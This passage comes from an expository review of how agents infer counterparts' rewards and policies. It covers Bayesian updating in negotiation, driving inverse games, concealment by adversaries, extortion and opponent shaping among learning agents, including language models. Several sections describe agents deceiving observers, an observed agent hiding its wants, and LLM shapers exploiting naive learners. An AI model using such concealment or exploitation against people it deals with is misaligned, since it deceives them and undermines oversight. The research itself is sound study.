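- The inferred game has equilibria that make no sense in the real setting, or lacks one that people have actually seen. Games X and Y would both fail this check if the observer had ever seen the players hunt hare together.
- The counterpart's observed actions score no better under the inferred rewards than actions it could have taken instead. *MA-UITD* uses this comparison as its test. On a record of successful stag hunts, Game Y would fail it, because a player whose partner hunts stag earns 2 from either action. Passing is only a minimum, however, since Game X would pass.
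- Predictions are accurate for familiar partners and fail for a new one. An observer should hold back the data on at least one partner to check this, because a good fit to past behaviour can hide the wrong incentives.
- A small change in the assumed reliability or learning rule leads to very different predictions.
- An agent that uses the inferred rewards to help its counterpart leaves the counterpart no better off.

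These checks all assume that the observed behaviour reflects what the agent wants. An agent that knows it is being observed may act to hide what it wants, and the false rewards inferred from its behaviour could pass every check.

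## Updating beliefs about a counterpart during an interaction

An observer with a long record of behaviour can infer rewards before it has to act. A negotiator or driver who meets a stranger has no such record. It sees one or two moves and has to respond while it is still unsure what the counterpart wants. Bayesian updating suits this situation because it keeps several possible reward functions in play and changes their probabilities after every move. The procedure has five steps:

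1. List the reward functions that the counterpart might have. Each one is a hypothesis.
2. Give each hypothesis a prior, which is its probability before the interaction starts. Past encounters with similar counterparts are the usual source.
3. After a move, work out how probable that move would have been under each hypothesis. This number is the *likelihood* of the hypothesis.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, and divide the results by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. The new probabilities are the *posterior*.
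5. Predict the next move by averaging over all the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next update.

In symbols, for a hypothesis h and a move m:

P(h given m) = P(m given h) × P(h) / sum over all h′ of P(m given h′) × P(h′)

Steps 1 and 3 are the most difficult. The list has to be complete, for the same reason as a list of types, and calculating the likelihoods requires a model of how the counterpart turns rewards into actions, such as quantal response. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model for both steps, to propose what an agent choosing between restaurants might prefer and to estimate which actions each preference would make likely. It then updates the beliefs with ordinary arithmetic. Even so, updating cannot distinguish between reward functions that predict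 the same behaviour.

### A negotiation over price and delivery

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to negotiations in which the parties exchange both offers and remarks. It treats a counterpart's reward for a deal as a weighted sum, with one weight per issue.

To get a likelihood from an offer, they assume that the counterpart starts with high demands and gradually concedes. At any moment it therefore has a target u′ for what a deal should be worth to it. A hypothesis is more likely the closer it brings the offer to this target:

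P(offer given h) is proportional to exp(−(U − u′)² / (2σ²))

U is the offer's value to the counterpart under hypothesis h, and σ is how far the counterpart's offers typically are from the target.

Suppose a supplier offers terms worth 0.9 to it on price and 0.3 on delivery. Its target is 0.8, σ is 0.2, and the agent initially considers two hypotheses equally probable.

| | Weight on price | Weight on delivery | Value of the offer | Likelihood | Posterior |
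|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.86 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.164 | 0.14 |

A supplier that cares mostly about delivery (hypothesis 2) is unlikely to make an offer worth only 0.42 to it, so the agent now thinks the supplier probably cares more about price (hypothesis 1). Suppose the agent considers a counter-offer worth 0.4 to the supplier on price and 0.9 on delivery, and the supplier accepts anything worth at least 0.6 overall. The counter-offer is worth 0.50 under hypothesis 1 and 0.80 under hypothesis 2. An agent that keeps only its best guess would predict a certain refusal, while an agent that uses the full posterior would predict a 14% chance of acceptance, because it still gives hypothesis 2 a probability of 14%.

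Next, the supplier says that price matters most. Konishi and colleagues use a language model to pick out such statements, and they assume that the probability of a party naming an issue equals that issue's share of the total weight. The statement therefore has a probability of 0.8 under hypothesis 1 and 0.2 under hypothesis 2. This multiplies the odds on hypothesis 1 by 4, from about 6 to 1 after the offer to about 24 to 1, which is a probability of 0.96.

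If the supplier says instead that delivery matters most, the odds shrink by the same factor and the probability falls to 0.60. A supplier that really cares about price can therefore undo most of what its offer revealed by saying one sentence, which costs it nothing. Saying it twice lowers the probability to 0.27, because the method treats every statement as independent evidence.

Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter in future work. For example, an agent might assume that its counterpart deliberately names the wrong issue in one statement out of four. The likelihoods of "delivery matters most" would then be 0.35 and 0.65, and hearing it once would lower the probability of hypothesis 1 to 0.77 instead of 0.60. If the agent thinks half of all statements are lies, it should ignore them.

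The conclusion from the offer itself is also fragile because it depends on the assumed target. With a target of 0.6, the offer misses the target by 0.18 under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing. With a target of 0.4, the probability of hypothesis 1 falls to 0.14. An agent that misjudges how fast its counterpart concedes can therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same offer.

The value of σ determines how much offers count relative to words. Konishi and colleagues set it to 1.0 in their runs. On the scale of this example, that setting would raise the probability of hypothesis 1 only to 0.52 after the offer, and a single false statement would then lower it to 0.21.

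### Six parties and three acceptable deals

Konishi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated negotiation about building a sports park. The six parties are a sports company, a tourism department, an environmental league, a labour union, neighbouring cities and a mayor. They have 24 rounds to settle five issues, and the company and the tourism department can each veto the result. Of the 720 possible deals, only 3 are acceptable to all six parties, and 21 are acceptable to at least five, including both veto holders. The language model GPT-4.1 played all the parties in 500 runs of each method.

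| Method, when all six parties use it | All six agree | At least five agree, including both veto holders |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating on offers and statements | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian updating on offers alone | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Language model guesses the others' scores directly | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Plain prompting without estimates | 0.37 | 0.76 |

Bayesian updating clearly helps the parties find a deal that suits everyone. The case for updating on statements as well as offers is weaker, because adding statements raises the rate of full agreement but slightly lowers the rate of partial agreement. When only the company keeps estimates, adding statements makes almost no difference, with full agreement at 0.46 against 0.45.

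The company's estimates of the other parties' scores were rough under every method. The mean squared error was 159 with offers and statements, 189 with offers alone, and 163 for the language model's direct guesses. These figures correspond to a typical error of about 13 points on a single option, on a scale where a party's best deal is worth 100 points to it. The direct guesses were nearly as accurate as the best method but led to about half as many full agreements. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method helps because its accuracy is more even across parties. However, its errors for individual parties range from 99 to 217, and those of the direct guesses from 96 to 238, a difference that seems too small to explain the gap in agreements.

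The errors for the environmental league were 324 with offers alone, 201 with offers and statements, and 129 for the direct guesses. The league cares about just two of the five issues. The Bayesian methods choose among 120 rankings of all five issues, combined with 720 sets of preferences over the options, and may have no hypothesis in which the other three issues count for nothing. Adding hypotheses might help more than adding evidence.

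Konishi and colleagues also assume that statements are broadly truthful. Their results therefore tell us little about a supplier that lies about delivery.

### Getting probabilities out of a language model

People are less orderly than simulated parties, and they reveal their priorities in jokes, complaints and half-finished arguments. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) studied records of people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person privately ranks the three goods, so the other side has six possible rankings. Cui and Lin computed a posterior over these rankings at each of 1,054 turns in 150 dialogues and measured its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the truth. The true ranking counts as 1 and the others as 0, so a lower score means the probabilities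 were closer to the truth.

| How the posterior comes about | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A language model scores the whole dialogue against each ranking, and a Bayesian update follows | 0.085 |
| A model learns to imitate the method above | 0.114 |
| Keyword rules supply the likelihoods | 0.134 |
| Every ranking gets the same probability | 0.139 |
| A model learns directly from the true rankings | 0.163 |
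| The agent updates on one new remark at a time, at the best setting | 0.176 |
| A much larger model answers five times, and its votes become probabilities | 0.194 |

Cui and Lin found that updating on one remark at a time, the textbook procedure, did worse than ignoring the conversation. The model's scores for single remarks were not reliable as probabilities, and the posterior got worse as evidence accumulated. Their best method avoids this problem by rescoring the whole dialogue at each turn. As written, though, their formula multiplies each new score into the previous posterior, so it counts early remarks repeatedly. They describe the scores as measures of compatibility and don't claim they are true likelihoods.

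The model trained on the true rankings picked the right ranking 45% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. But its Brier score was worse than it would have been if it had given every ranking equal probability, because it was too confident when it was wrong. Measuring only how often the top guess is right would not reveal this overconfidence.

An agent may also state a good posterior and then fail to act on it. Cui and Lin examined 116 decisions in which the imitating model had put the highest probability on the true ranking. In 67 of them, its action differed from the one a planner would have chosen from the same posterior. When they replaced the model's posterior with certainty in a wrong ranking, it changed its action or bid on only 1.8% of turns. This mismatch cannot arise in their original method, which passes the posterior directly to a planner.

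Training can teach a model to update its beliefs better, but how much it improves depends on the answers it learns from. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and then sees which one the user preferred. Without training, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the users' true choices, and 84% after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations.

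The model learns more from the ideal assistant's guesses than from the user's actual choices, probably because in the early rounds those choices depend on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, so training on them penalises sensible guesses. The ideal assistant's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far, which is also all that the model has.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also use a check that any builder could copy. They shuffled the earlier rounds, because the order of the evidence should not matter when the user's preferences stay the same. The trained models' accuracy did not change significantly.

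### A driver who may turn left

On the road, an agent has a fraction of a second to infer other drivers' goals from their movements. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot car that meets another driver at an intersection, who will either go straight or turn left. The robot knows that the driver wants to reach a goal with little effort and without a crash, but not where the goal is.

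Many earlier methods pick the single goal that makes the observed movements most probable, called the *maximum likelihood* estimate. This estimate can be badly misleading before the driver commits to a turn. Suppose the movements so far have a likelihood of 0.51 if the driver is going straight and 0.50 if the driver is turning left. The maximum likelihood estimate is "straight", as it would be if the likelihoods were 0.99 and 0.01. A planner that receives only this estimate cannot distinguish the two cases. With equal priors, the posterior in the first case would be 50.5% for going straight, and a sensible planner would slow down. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a robot that treated the maximum likelihood estimate as certain entered the intersection and could not avoid a collision when the driver turned.

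Computing the exact posterior is impractical here, because the goal could be anywhere and each candidate requires solving a game between two moving cars. Jain and colleagues therefore train a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks that compress data into a few hidden numbers and reconstruct the data from them. Theirs has a game solver built in, and training works as follows:

1. The first network, the encoder, reads the cars' positions and directions over the last 15 time steps. It produces a bell-shaped distribution over 16 hidden numbers, which have no meaning of their own.
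2. The second network, the decoder, takes a sample of these numbers and turns it into a possible goal for the driver.
3. The game solver computes the paths that both cars would take in equilibrium if the driver had this goal.
4. Training adjusts the networks so that these paths come closer to the observed ones.

The quantity that training maximises is

average of log P(observed paths given z) − D(encoder's distribution of z, prior of z)

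where z stands for the hidden numbers and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term rewards goals that explain the paths. The second stops the encoder from claiming more certainty than the paths justify. To improve the networks, the training procedure must also know how the equilibrium paths would shift if the goal moved slightly, which it gets by differentiating the equilibrium conditions.

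The solver works only with goals, so the decoder has to produce them, even though the drivers' true goals are unlabelled. The decoder can also turn a single bell-shaped distribution into two separate clusters of goals, one for each direction. Training on 560 simulated encounters took about 14 hours on a desktop computer. Afterwards, the robot no longer needs the solver for inference and can draw 1,000 samples from the approximate posterior in about 7 milliseconds.

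Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials and counted a collision whenever the robot came closer to the other car than a robot that knew the true goal ever did.

| Goal that the robot plans for | Collisions when the driver turns left and arrives first | Collisions when the driver turns left and the robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| All goals, weighted by the posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| The most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
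| Maximum likelihood, with a random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, with a starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A goal drawn from the learned prior, ignoring the driver's movements | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Estimating the driver's goal by maximum likelihood was hardly safer than ignoring the driver's movements altogether. Using the most probable goal in the posterior avoided most of the collisions, even though it is also a single estimate. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the observations with a good prior.

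Keeping the whole posterior adds less. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 trials, so the difference between 0.78% and zero is probably one collision. Those in the second column are consistent with 580 trials, which would mean 5 collisions instead of 13. When the driver went straight, planning with the most probable goal was the most efficient, while planning with the full posterior made the robot slightly too cautious in a few trials.

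The posterior also shows when behaviour is uninformative. In another simulation, one car follows another on a single-lane road, and the observer estimates the rear driver's preferred speed. If the front car is faster than that speed, the rear driver travels at the preferred speed and the posterior is narrow. If the front car is slower, the rear driver has to match it, and the posterior stays almost as wide as the prior.

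Other evidence, such as a car's appearance, can help before the car has done anything informative. Jain and colleagues gave the system camera images in a world where blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. When the driver turned left and arrived first, the collision rate fell from 1.57% to zero. In a more realistic version, trucks could not turn left and cars could go either way. Images reduced the rate for cars turning left from 1.73% to 0.58%. Each change probably amounts to about two collisions, so the clearer benefit is that the robot swerved less when the other vehicle was going straight.

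All these drivers were simulated. They knew the robot's goal, played exactly the game the solver assumes, and never tried to disguise a turn. Real drivers will fit the model less well, so collision rates with them would probably be higher.

### Counterparts that hide their rewards

A counterpart that gains from being misunderstood may choose its moves based on how the agent will update its beliefs. It can sometimes hide its reward function with little loss in performance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a radar whose opponent could jam it more effectively after inferring what it is trying to measure. The radar deliberately performs slightly worse so that its behaviour barely passes the mathematical test for maximising any reward function at all.

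*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a negotiating program that picks its bids at random from a range, partly to make its strategy harder to detect. It estimates the other side's preferences just by counting how often each option appears in the other side's bids, and it sorts counterparts into three types by how they concede. The program came second in a 2022 competition, 0.001 points behind the winner, so an agent should expect some concealment even from simple counterparts.

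*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender in which one side's gain is the other's loss. As in Harsanyi's games, a lottery first draws the attacker's reward function, and only the attacker sees the result. In each round, both players act at the same time and then see each other's actions and the new situation.

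To update its belief with Bayes' rule, the defender needs to know how likely the attacker would be to choose the observed action under each possible reward function, which means knowing the attacker's policy. The attacker has good reason to keep that policy secret and to choose one whose actions mislead the defender.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the setting with a thief and a guard, who each go to either a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds. An item from the museum is worth 2/3 to the thief and one from the gallery 1/3, but the thief gets only half the value if the guard is in the same place. An old record suggests that thieves prefer the gallery. If the guard relies on it and stays there, the thief robs the museum twice and earns 4/3. A guard who learns during the game tosses a coin to choose a place in the first round, sees the thief go to the museum, and guards the museum in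 the second. The thief then earns 1/2 on average in the first round and 1/3 in the second, for a total of 5/6.

This total assumes that the thief goes straight for the museum, but a thief who thinks ahead can earn more by visiting the gallery first. That visit earns only 1/4 on average, but it misleads the guard into going to the gallery in the second round. The thief then takes 2/3 from the unguarded museum, for a total of 11/12.

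If the guard initially considers both preferences equally likely, its best response in seven cases out of eight is to go where the thief went, and in the eighth it is to go to the other place. The table gives the thief's average total under each rule.

| Guard's rule | Thief goes to the museum first | Thief goes to the gallery first |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the gallery, as the old record suggests | 1.33 | 0.83 |
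| Toss a coin in both rounds | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Toss a coin, then always go where the thief went | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Toss a coin, then go where the thief went 7 times in 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Under the last rule, the thief gains nothing from a feint and never earns more than 0.875. In equilibrium, the thief feints half the time, so the first visit carries no information and the guard's posterior stays at 50%. Seven times in eight, the guard still goes to the place the thief visited first, because any other proportion would let the thief earn more by always feinting or never feinting.

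In larger games, Zhang and colleagues find such strategies by solving a second game, the *dual game*. The defender keeps one number, in place of a probability, for each reward function the attacker might have. In the dual game, the attacker chooses its own reward function and receives the corresponding number in addition to its usual reward. The defender picks the policy that minimizes the attacker's best possible total, which limits what the attacker can earn under every reward function. When the attacker acts, the defender switches to a new set of numbers that it has already calculated for that action. It can do this without knowing the attacker's policy, because it only needs to see the attacker's actions.

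Zhang and colleagues tested an approximate version of their method on simulated computer networks with 6 to 10 nodes and ten possible aims for the attacker. Attackers earned less against it than against a defender that had inferred their aim from earlier attacks. This comparison favoured the new method because the attacker's aim had usually changed since those attacks. Zhang and colleagues believe the defender benefits because an attacker can deceive only for so long before it has to pursue its real aim. This is less reassuring when the attacker needs only one successful move at the end.

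The method also assumes the two sides' interests are completely opposed. At the unmarked junction, planning against the worst possible counterpart would miss opportunities to cooperate. The defender also still needs a complete list of the attacker's possible reward functions.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where the deceiver is not one of the types the other player considers. In its game, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money in each of 12 rounds. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round. The receiver considers three types of sender: two selfish ones with different limits and one that makes offers at random. Refusing low offers can push a selfish sender to offer more, but it has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept any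 offer from a random sender.

A more sophisticated sender can exploit the receiver's inferences by starting with a fairly generous offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver concludes that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps this belief because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers. In the simulations, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

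Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, so the receiver never checks whether even the best one fits. For example, if there are eleven possible offers between 0 and 1, the chance that a truly random sender's last eleven offers are all 0 or 0.1 is about seven in a billion. Alon and colleagues therefore add an alarm that goes off when a counterpart's behaviour differs too much from what the receiver expects. The receiver then stops relying on its posterior and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to continue playing even when this lowers its own reward. It can do this without understanding the deception, and the threat of refusal makes deception less attractive.

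In tests, the alarm reduced exploitation and led to more equal results, both in this game and in one with completely opposed interests. A sender that knows about the alarm can still try to stay just below its threshold, but this limits how much it can take. A lower threshold would catch more of these senders, but the receiver would also refuse more deals with honest but unusual counterparts.

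## Predicting actions without recovering rewards

An agent can predict its counterpart's actions without knowing what the counterpart wants. It can use a *policy model*, which estimates how likely each next action is given what has happened so far. For example, someone who has seen a neighbour give way at the same junction fifty times can cross with some confidence without knowing whether the neighbour is altruistic or just not in a hurry.

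Much of the research uses the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each cooperate or defect. The table lists the agent's reward first.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In a single round, each player therefore does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves.

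The oldest policy models count another agent's past actions. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace them back to *fictitious play*, a 1951 method in which each player treats the other's past action frequencies as probabilities. This works badly against *tit-for-tat*, a policy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If the agent alternates between cooperating and defecting, tit-for-tat cooperates half the time, so fictitious play predicts a 50% chance of cooperation in every round, even though the agent could have predicted each move with certainty from its own previous one.

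### Matching a counterpart to known policies

An agent can save time by starting from a library of complete policies, written by experts or learned in earlier encounters. It gives each policy a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule, as it would with reward functions. Albrecht and Stone call this type-based reasoning, after Harsanyi's types, but here a type only has to specify behaviour.

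If the library contains the counterpart's policy, or one close to it, a few observations are often enough to find it. If it contains nothing similar, the predictions can be wrong with no sign of the error in the probabilities. Similarly, the receiver in Alon and colleagues' game never doubted that it faced a random sender.

Sometimes the agent can tell two policies apart only by taking a risk. Suppose both players have always cooperated and 50 rounds remain. The counterpart may cooperate unconditionally, or it may follow a *grim* policy, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. A self-interested agent could defect once to find out. Against the unconditional cooperator, it would gain 50, because it could keep defecting and earn 2 per round instead of 1. Against the grim policy, it would earn 2 once and then nothing, which is 48 less than by cooperating. The test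 is therefore worthwhile only if the agent thinks the chance that the counterpart cooperates unconditionally is above 0.49. Agents that explore by acting at random ignore this risk. Albrecht and Stone describe planners that consider both what an action may reveal and how it may change the rest of the interaction.

### Learning a compact description

Without a library, the agent has to build a model from the counterpart's past actions. It could count actions separately after each possible recent history, but the number of histories grows quickly with their length. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so the agent needs 4 sets of probabilities if it looks back one round and 1,024 if it looks back five. Looking back ten rounds requires more than a million, too many to estimate from the play of any one counterpart.

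Compact models avoid this by assuming structure. Tit-for-tat, for example, can be written as a two-state machine, with one state for cooperating and one for defecting, where the other player's last move determines the next state. In the 1990s, Carmel and Markovitch built agents that searched for a small machine consistent with everything the counterpart had done and revised it whenever a prediction failed. This search can be computationally very hard, and it assumes that the counterpart never chooses at random. Researchers have since used decision trees and neural networks.

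Recent methods often combine stored experience with a learned model. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed library adapts poorly when partners keep changing. Their agent retrieves relevant records of how others behaved, and a second network uses them to set the parameters of the agent's own policy. *SOM* (2026) has a language model first set out which factors influence an opponent's decision, then predict the action.

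An agent can play well without an accurate model of its opponent's policy. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested language models in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places and 50 rounds per match. The winner of each round gains a point and the loser loses one. The opponents were programs that predict the other player and adapt, so the researchers knew the true probability of every move. After training on good moves from recorded games, the small model Qwen2.5-7B improved its average score as seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 against one of these programs. A version that also learned to write out its predictions played better too, but its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, which is worse than the 0.052 it would have got by always answering "50%".

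The larger model GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring its opponent's beliefs but could use them when told. It chose the best action in 67% of 54 decisions without the opponent's true beliefs and in 96% with them. It is therefore useful to ask a model for its predictions and score them separately from its actions, because the actions may score well due to a habit that happens to work against one opponent.

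### Training against a varied population

An agent can learn how to adapt to new counterparts instead of modelling each one from scratch. During training, it meets many different counterparts and keeps a record of each *episode* (one complete game of many rounds). If a good reply depends on who the counterpart is, training rewards the agent for working that out from the record. After training, the agent can adapt to a stranger within a single episode without further changes to its network.

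In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of training can also produce cooperation. Their agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the rewards above for 100 rounds per episode. In half of the episodes, a learner played another learner. In the other half, it played a fixed policy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner was not told which kind of counterpart it had. The random policies had no reward function, so there was none for the learner to infer.

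Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. The first, A2C, is a standard method that makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. The second trains a small network to predict how a game will continue, including both players' moves and the agent's own reward. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts its choice slightly towards the action that earned more. After 20,000 games, it retrains the network on all games so far, and it repeats this cycle 30 times.

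With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the random policies. They also defected when each learner started the episode with a label that gave either the five numbers of a random policy or a marker for another learner.

More information made cooperation collapse because a learner with labels no longer has to infer anything from its counterpart's moves. It can look up a good reply to each random policy and defect whenever the label indicates another learner. Its counterpart then has nothing to gain by cooperating. A learner without labels has to keep responding to what its counterpart does, so the counterpart can influence it.

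Language models can stop cooperating in a similar way. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues found that several open models initially tended to cooperate but became greedy in three games when trained against one another with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How extortion led to cooperation

A counterpart can take advantage of an agent that adapts quickly. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability 0.8 after the agent has cooperated, and never after the agent has defected. Each time the agent cooperates, it loses 1 and has an 80% chance of receiving 2 in the next round, for an average gain of 0.6. An agent that adapts well will therefore learn to always cooperate. It then earns 0.6 per round, while the counterpart, which still defects one time in five, earns 1.2. Each would have earned 1 if both had always cooperated.

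William Press and Freeman Dyson described such *extortion* policies in 2012. In a long game, the policy in this example earns exactly twice as much as the agent on average, however the agent plays. An agent that always defects can't be extorted, because both players then earn 0. The agent that adapts earns more than 0, but its counterpart gets most of the benefit.

Weis and colleagues tested this by first training an agent against the random policies alone. It learned to find a good reply to each one within the episode. They then froze its network, which could still adapt within an episode, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to steer the frozen one into cooperating on unfair terms. It earned about 1.25 per round with A2C. With the prediction-based method it earned about 0.9, which was still more than the frozen agent received.

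Next, two extortioners learned from playing each other. To see why this can lead to cooperation, suppose a player cooperates with probability c after the other has cooperated and with probability d after the other has defected. Each time the other cooperates instead of defecting, its average gain is

2 × (c − d) − 1

This is positive if c exceeds d by more than one half. Two extortioners who start with c = 0.8 and d = 0 therefore both gain by cooperating more, which each can do by raising its own c. When c reaches 1 for both, they are playing tit-for-tat and neither is extorting the other.

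The same pressure can also raise d, because forgiving a defection makes further cooperation from the other player more likely. If d comes within one half of c, defecting becomes worthwhile again. Cooperation lasted with the prediction-based method, but some pairs of A2C extortioners cooperated at first and later went back to defecting. A rise in d may explain their return to defection, although Weis and colleagues attribute it to unstable training.

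The random policies make learners adapt, since cooperating with most of them would be a mistake. Among random policies that react only to the agent's last move, c exceeds d by more than one half in only one in eight cases. A learner therefore has to find out whether its counterpart reciprocates before deciding how to play.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, had already found this path to cooperation with two kinds of agent. *Naive learners* update their policies after each batch of games as if the other agents' policies were fixed. *Learning-aware* agents observe many games in a row and account for how their own behaviour changes the others' learning. When both kinds were present during training, the learning-aware agents extorted naive learners but cooperated with each other. Without naive learners, they could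 not escape mutual defection. The learners in the newer experiment fill both roles, since they adapt within an episode and learn to influence others over many episodes.

This is encouraging evidence that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate without inferring each other's rewards. However, all the learners had the same rewards in a simple game with an obvious cooperative outcome. Weis and colleagues did not test agents that want different things and disagree about what exchange is fair.

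### Influencing how a counterpart learns

Extortion is one use of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent chooses its actions for their effect on how its counterpart learns. The best-known early method is LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ be the parameters of the agent's policy, φ those of the counterpart's policy, and V₁ and V₂ the rewards that the agent and the counterpart can expect. A naive learner with step size α changes its parameters to

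φ′ = φ + α × (slope of V₂ with respect to φ)

An agent using LOLA looks for the θ that makes V₁(θ, φ′) large, so it evaluates its policy against the counterpart's policy after the counterpart's next update. To calculate φ′, the agent must know the counterpart's current policy, rewards and learning rule. A variant estimates the policy from observed actions, but still needs the rewards and learning rule.

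Later methods need less information about the counterpart. M-FOS (2022) learns from experience how its behaviour changes the counterpart, so it does not need to know the counterpart's learning rule. But it still observes the counterpart's policy in simple games and the counterpart's rewards in a more complex one. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object that M-FOS also has to reset its counterpart to the starting point repeatedly during training, which a real rival would be unlikely to allow. Their agents, called Reciprocators, receive extra reward for returning favours and harms. Reciprocators do not need to know how the counterpart learns, but they do observe its rewards.

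Piche and colleagues train language models with another method, Advantage Alignment. It encourages an agent to help its counterpart when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages helping when the agent has done worse. The method needs the counterpart's rewards during training, but the trained model acts only on its own observations. These models cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

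In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match. Once trained, their method, DUOS, uses only the agent's own rewards and the moves it observes. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 93%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, without further changes. The learner cooperated in just 14% of rounds, so the high figure must have come from how DUOS kept changing its behaviour, not from its final policy. Two copies of DUOS ended up cooperating with each other almost all the time.

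| Method | What it uses about the counterpart |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy, rewards and learning rule |
| LOLA with an estimated policy | Observed actions, rewards and learning rule |
| M-FOS | Policy or rewards, depending on the game |
| Reciprocators | Observed actions and rewards |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards during training, then only its own observations |
| Meulemans and colleagues' method | Only the history of play |
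| DUOS | Simulated counterparts during training, then only observed actions |

Shaping also works between language models, at least in small experiments. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents based on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each episode had 20 rounds. One agent, the naive learner, updated its network after every episode, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five. The shaper's prompt contained the reward table for both players and a running tally of all earlier outcomes, from which the shaper could notice how the learner was changing. It did not see the learner's network or learning rule.

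In the prisoner's dilemma they used, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Chicken resembles the junction, since each player wants the other to give way. The table gives the average reward per round after training.

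| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The same method nearly eliminated one counterpart's reward in the prisoner's dilemma and tripled another's in the stag hunt. The outcomes differed because the shaper can do well in the stag hunt only if its counterpart does too.

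The extra information in the prompt does not explain these results by itself. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a tally of the current episode, both players still ended up with 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The result in the prisoner's dilemma is more extreme than the extortion described above. The counterpart could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it had not found a good response to the shaper. It may have come to defect too rarely to discover that defection would earn it more. Garcia Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's learning settings for different games and counterparts, while the naive learners used almost the same settings throughout. A shaper that met a stranger in the real world could not be tuned this way. I therefore take the figures as evidence that small language models can be vulnerable to exploitation, but I don't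 expect it to be this complete elsewhere.

An agent may also try to influence what its counterpart believes. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that predicts how several of the agent's moves would change the counterpart's beliefs. The agent's rewards determine whether it reveals or hides its intentions. The method can help in controlled games with partly shared interests, but it is sensitive to its technical settings in richer games where players have hidden roles.

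### When incentives or counterparts change

A policy model is most useful when the future resembles the past. If the incentives change, a reward model has an advantage, because the agent can change one reward in the model and work out the best action again.

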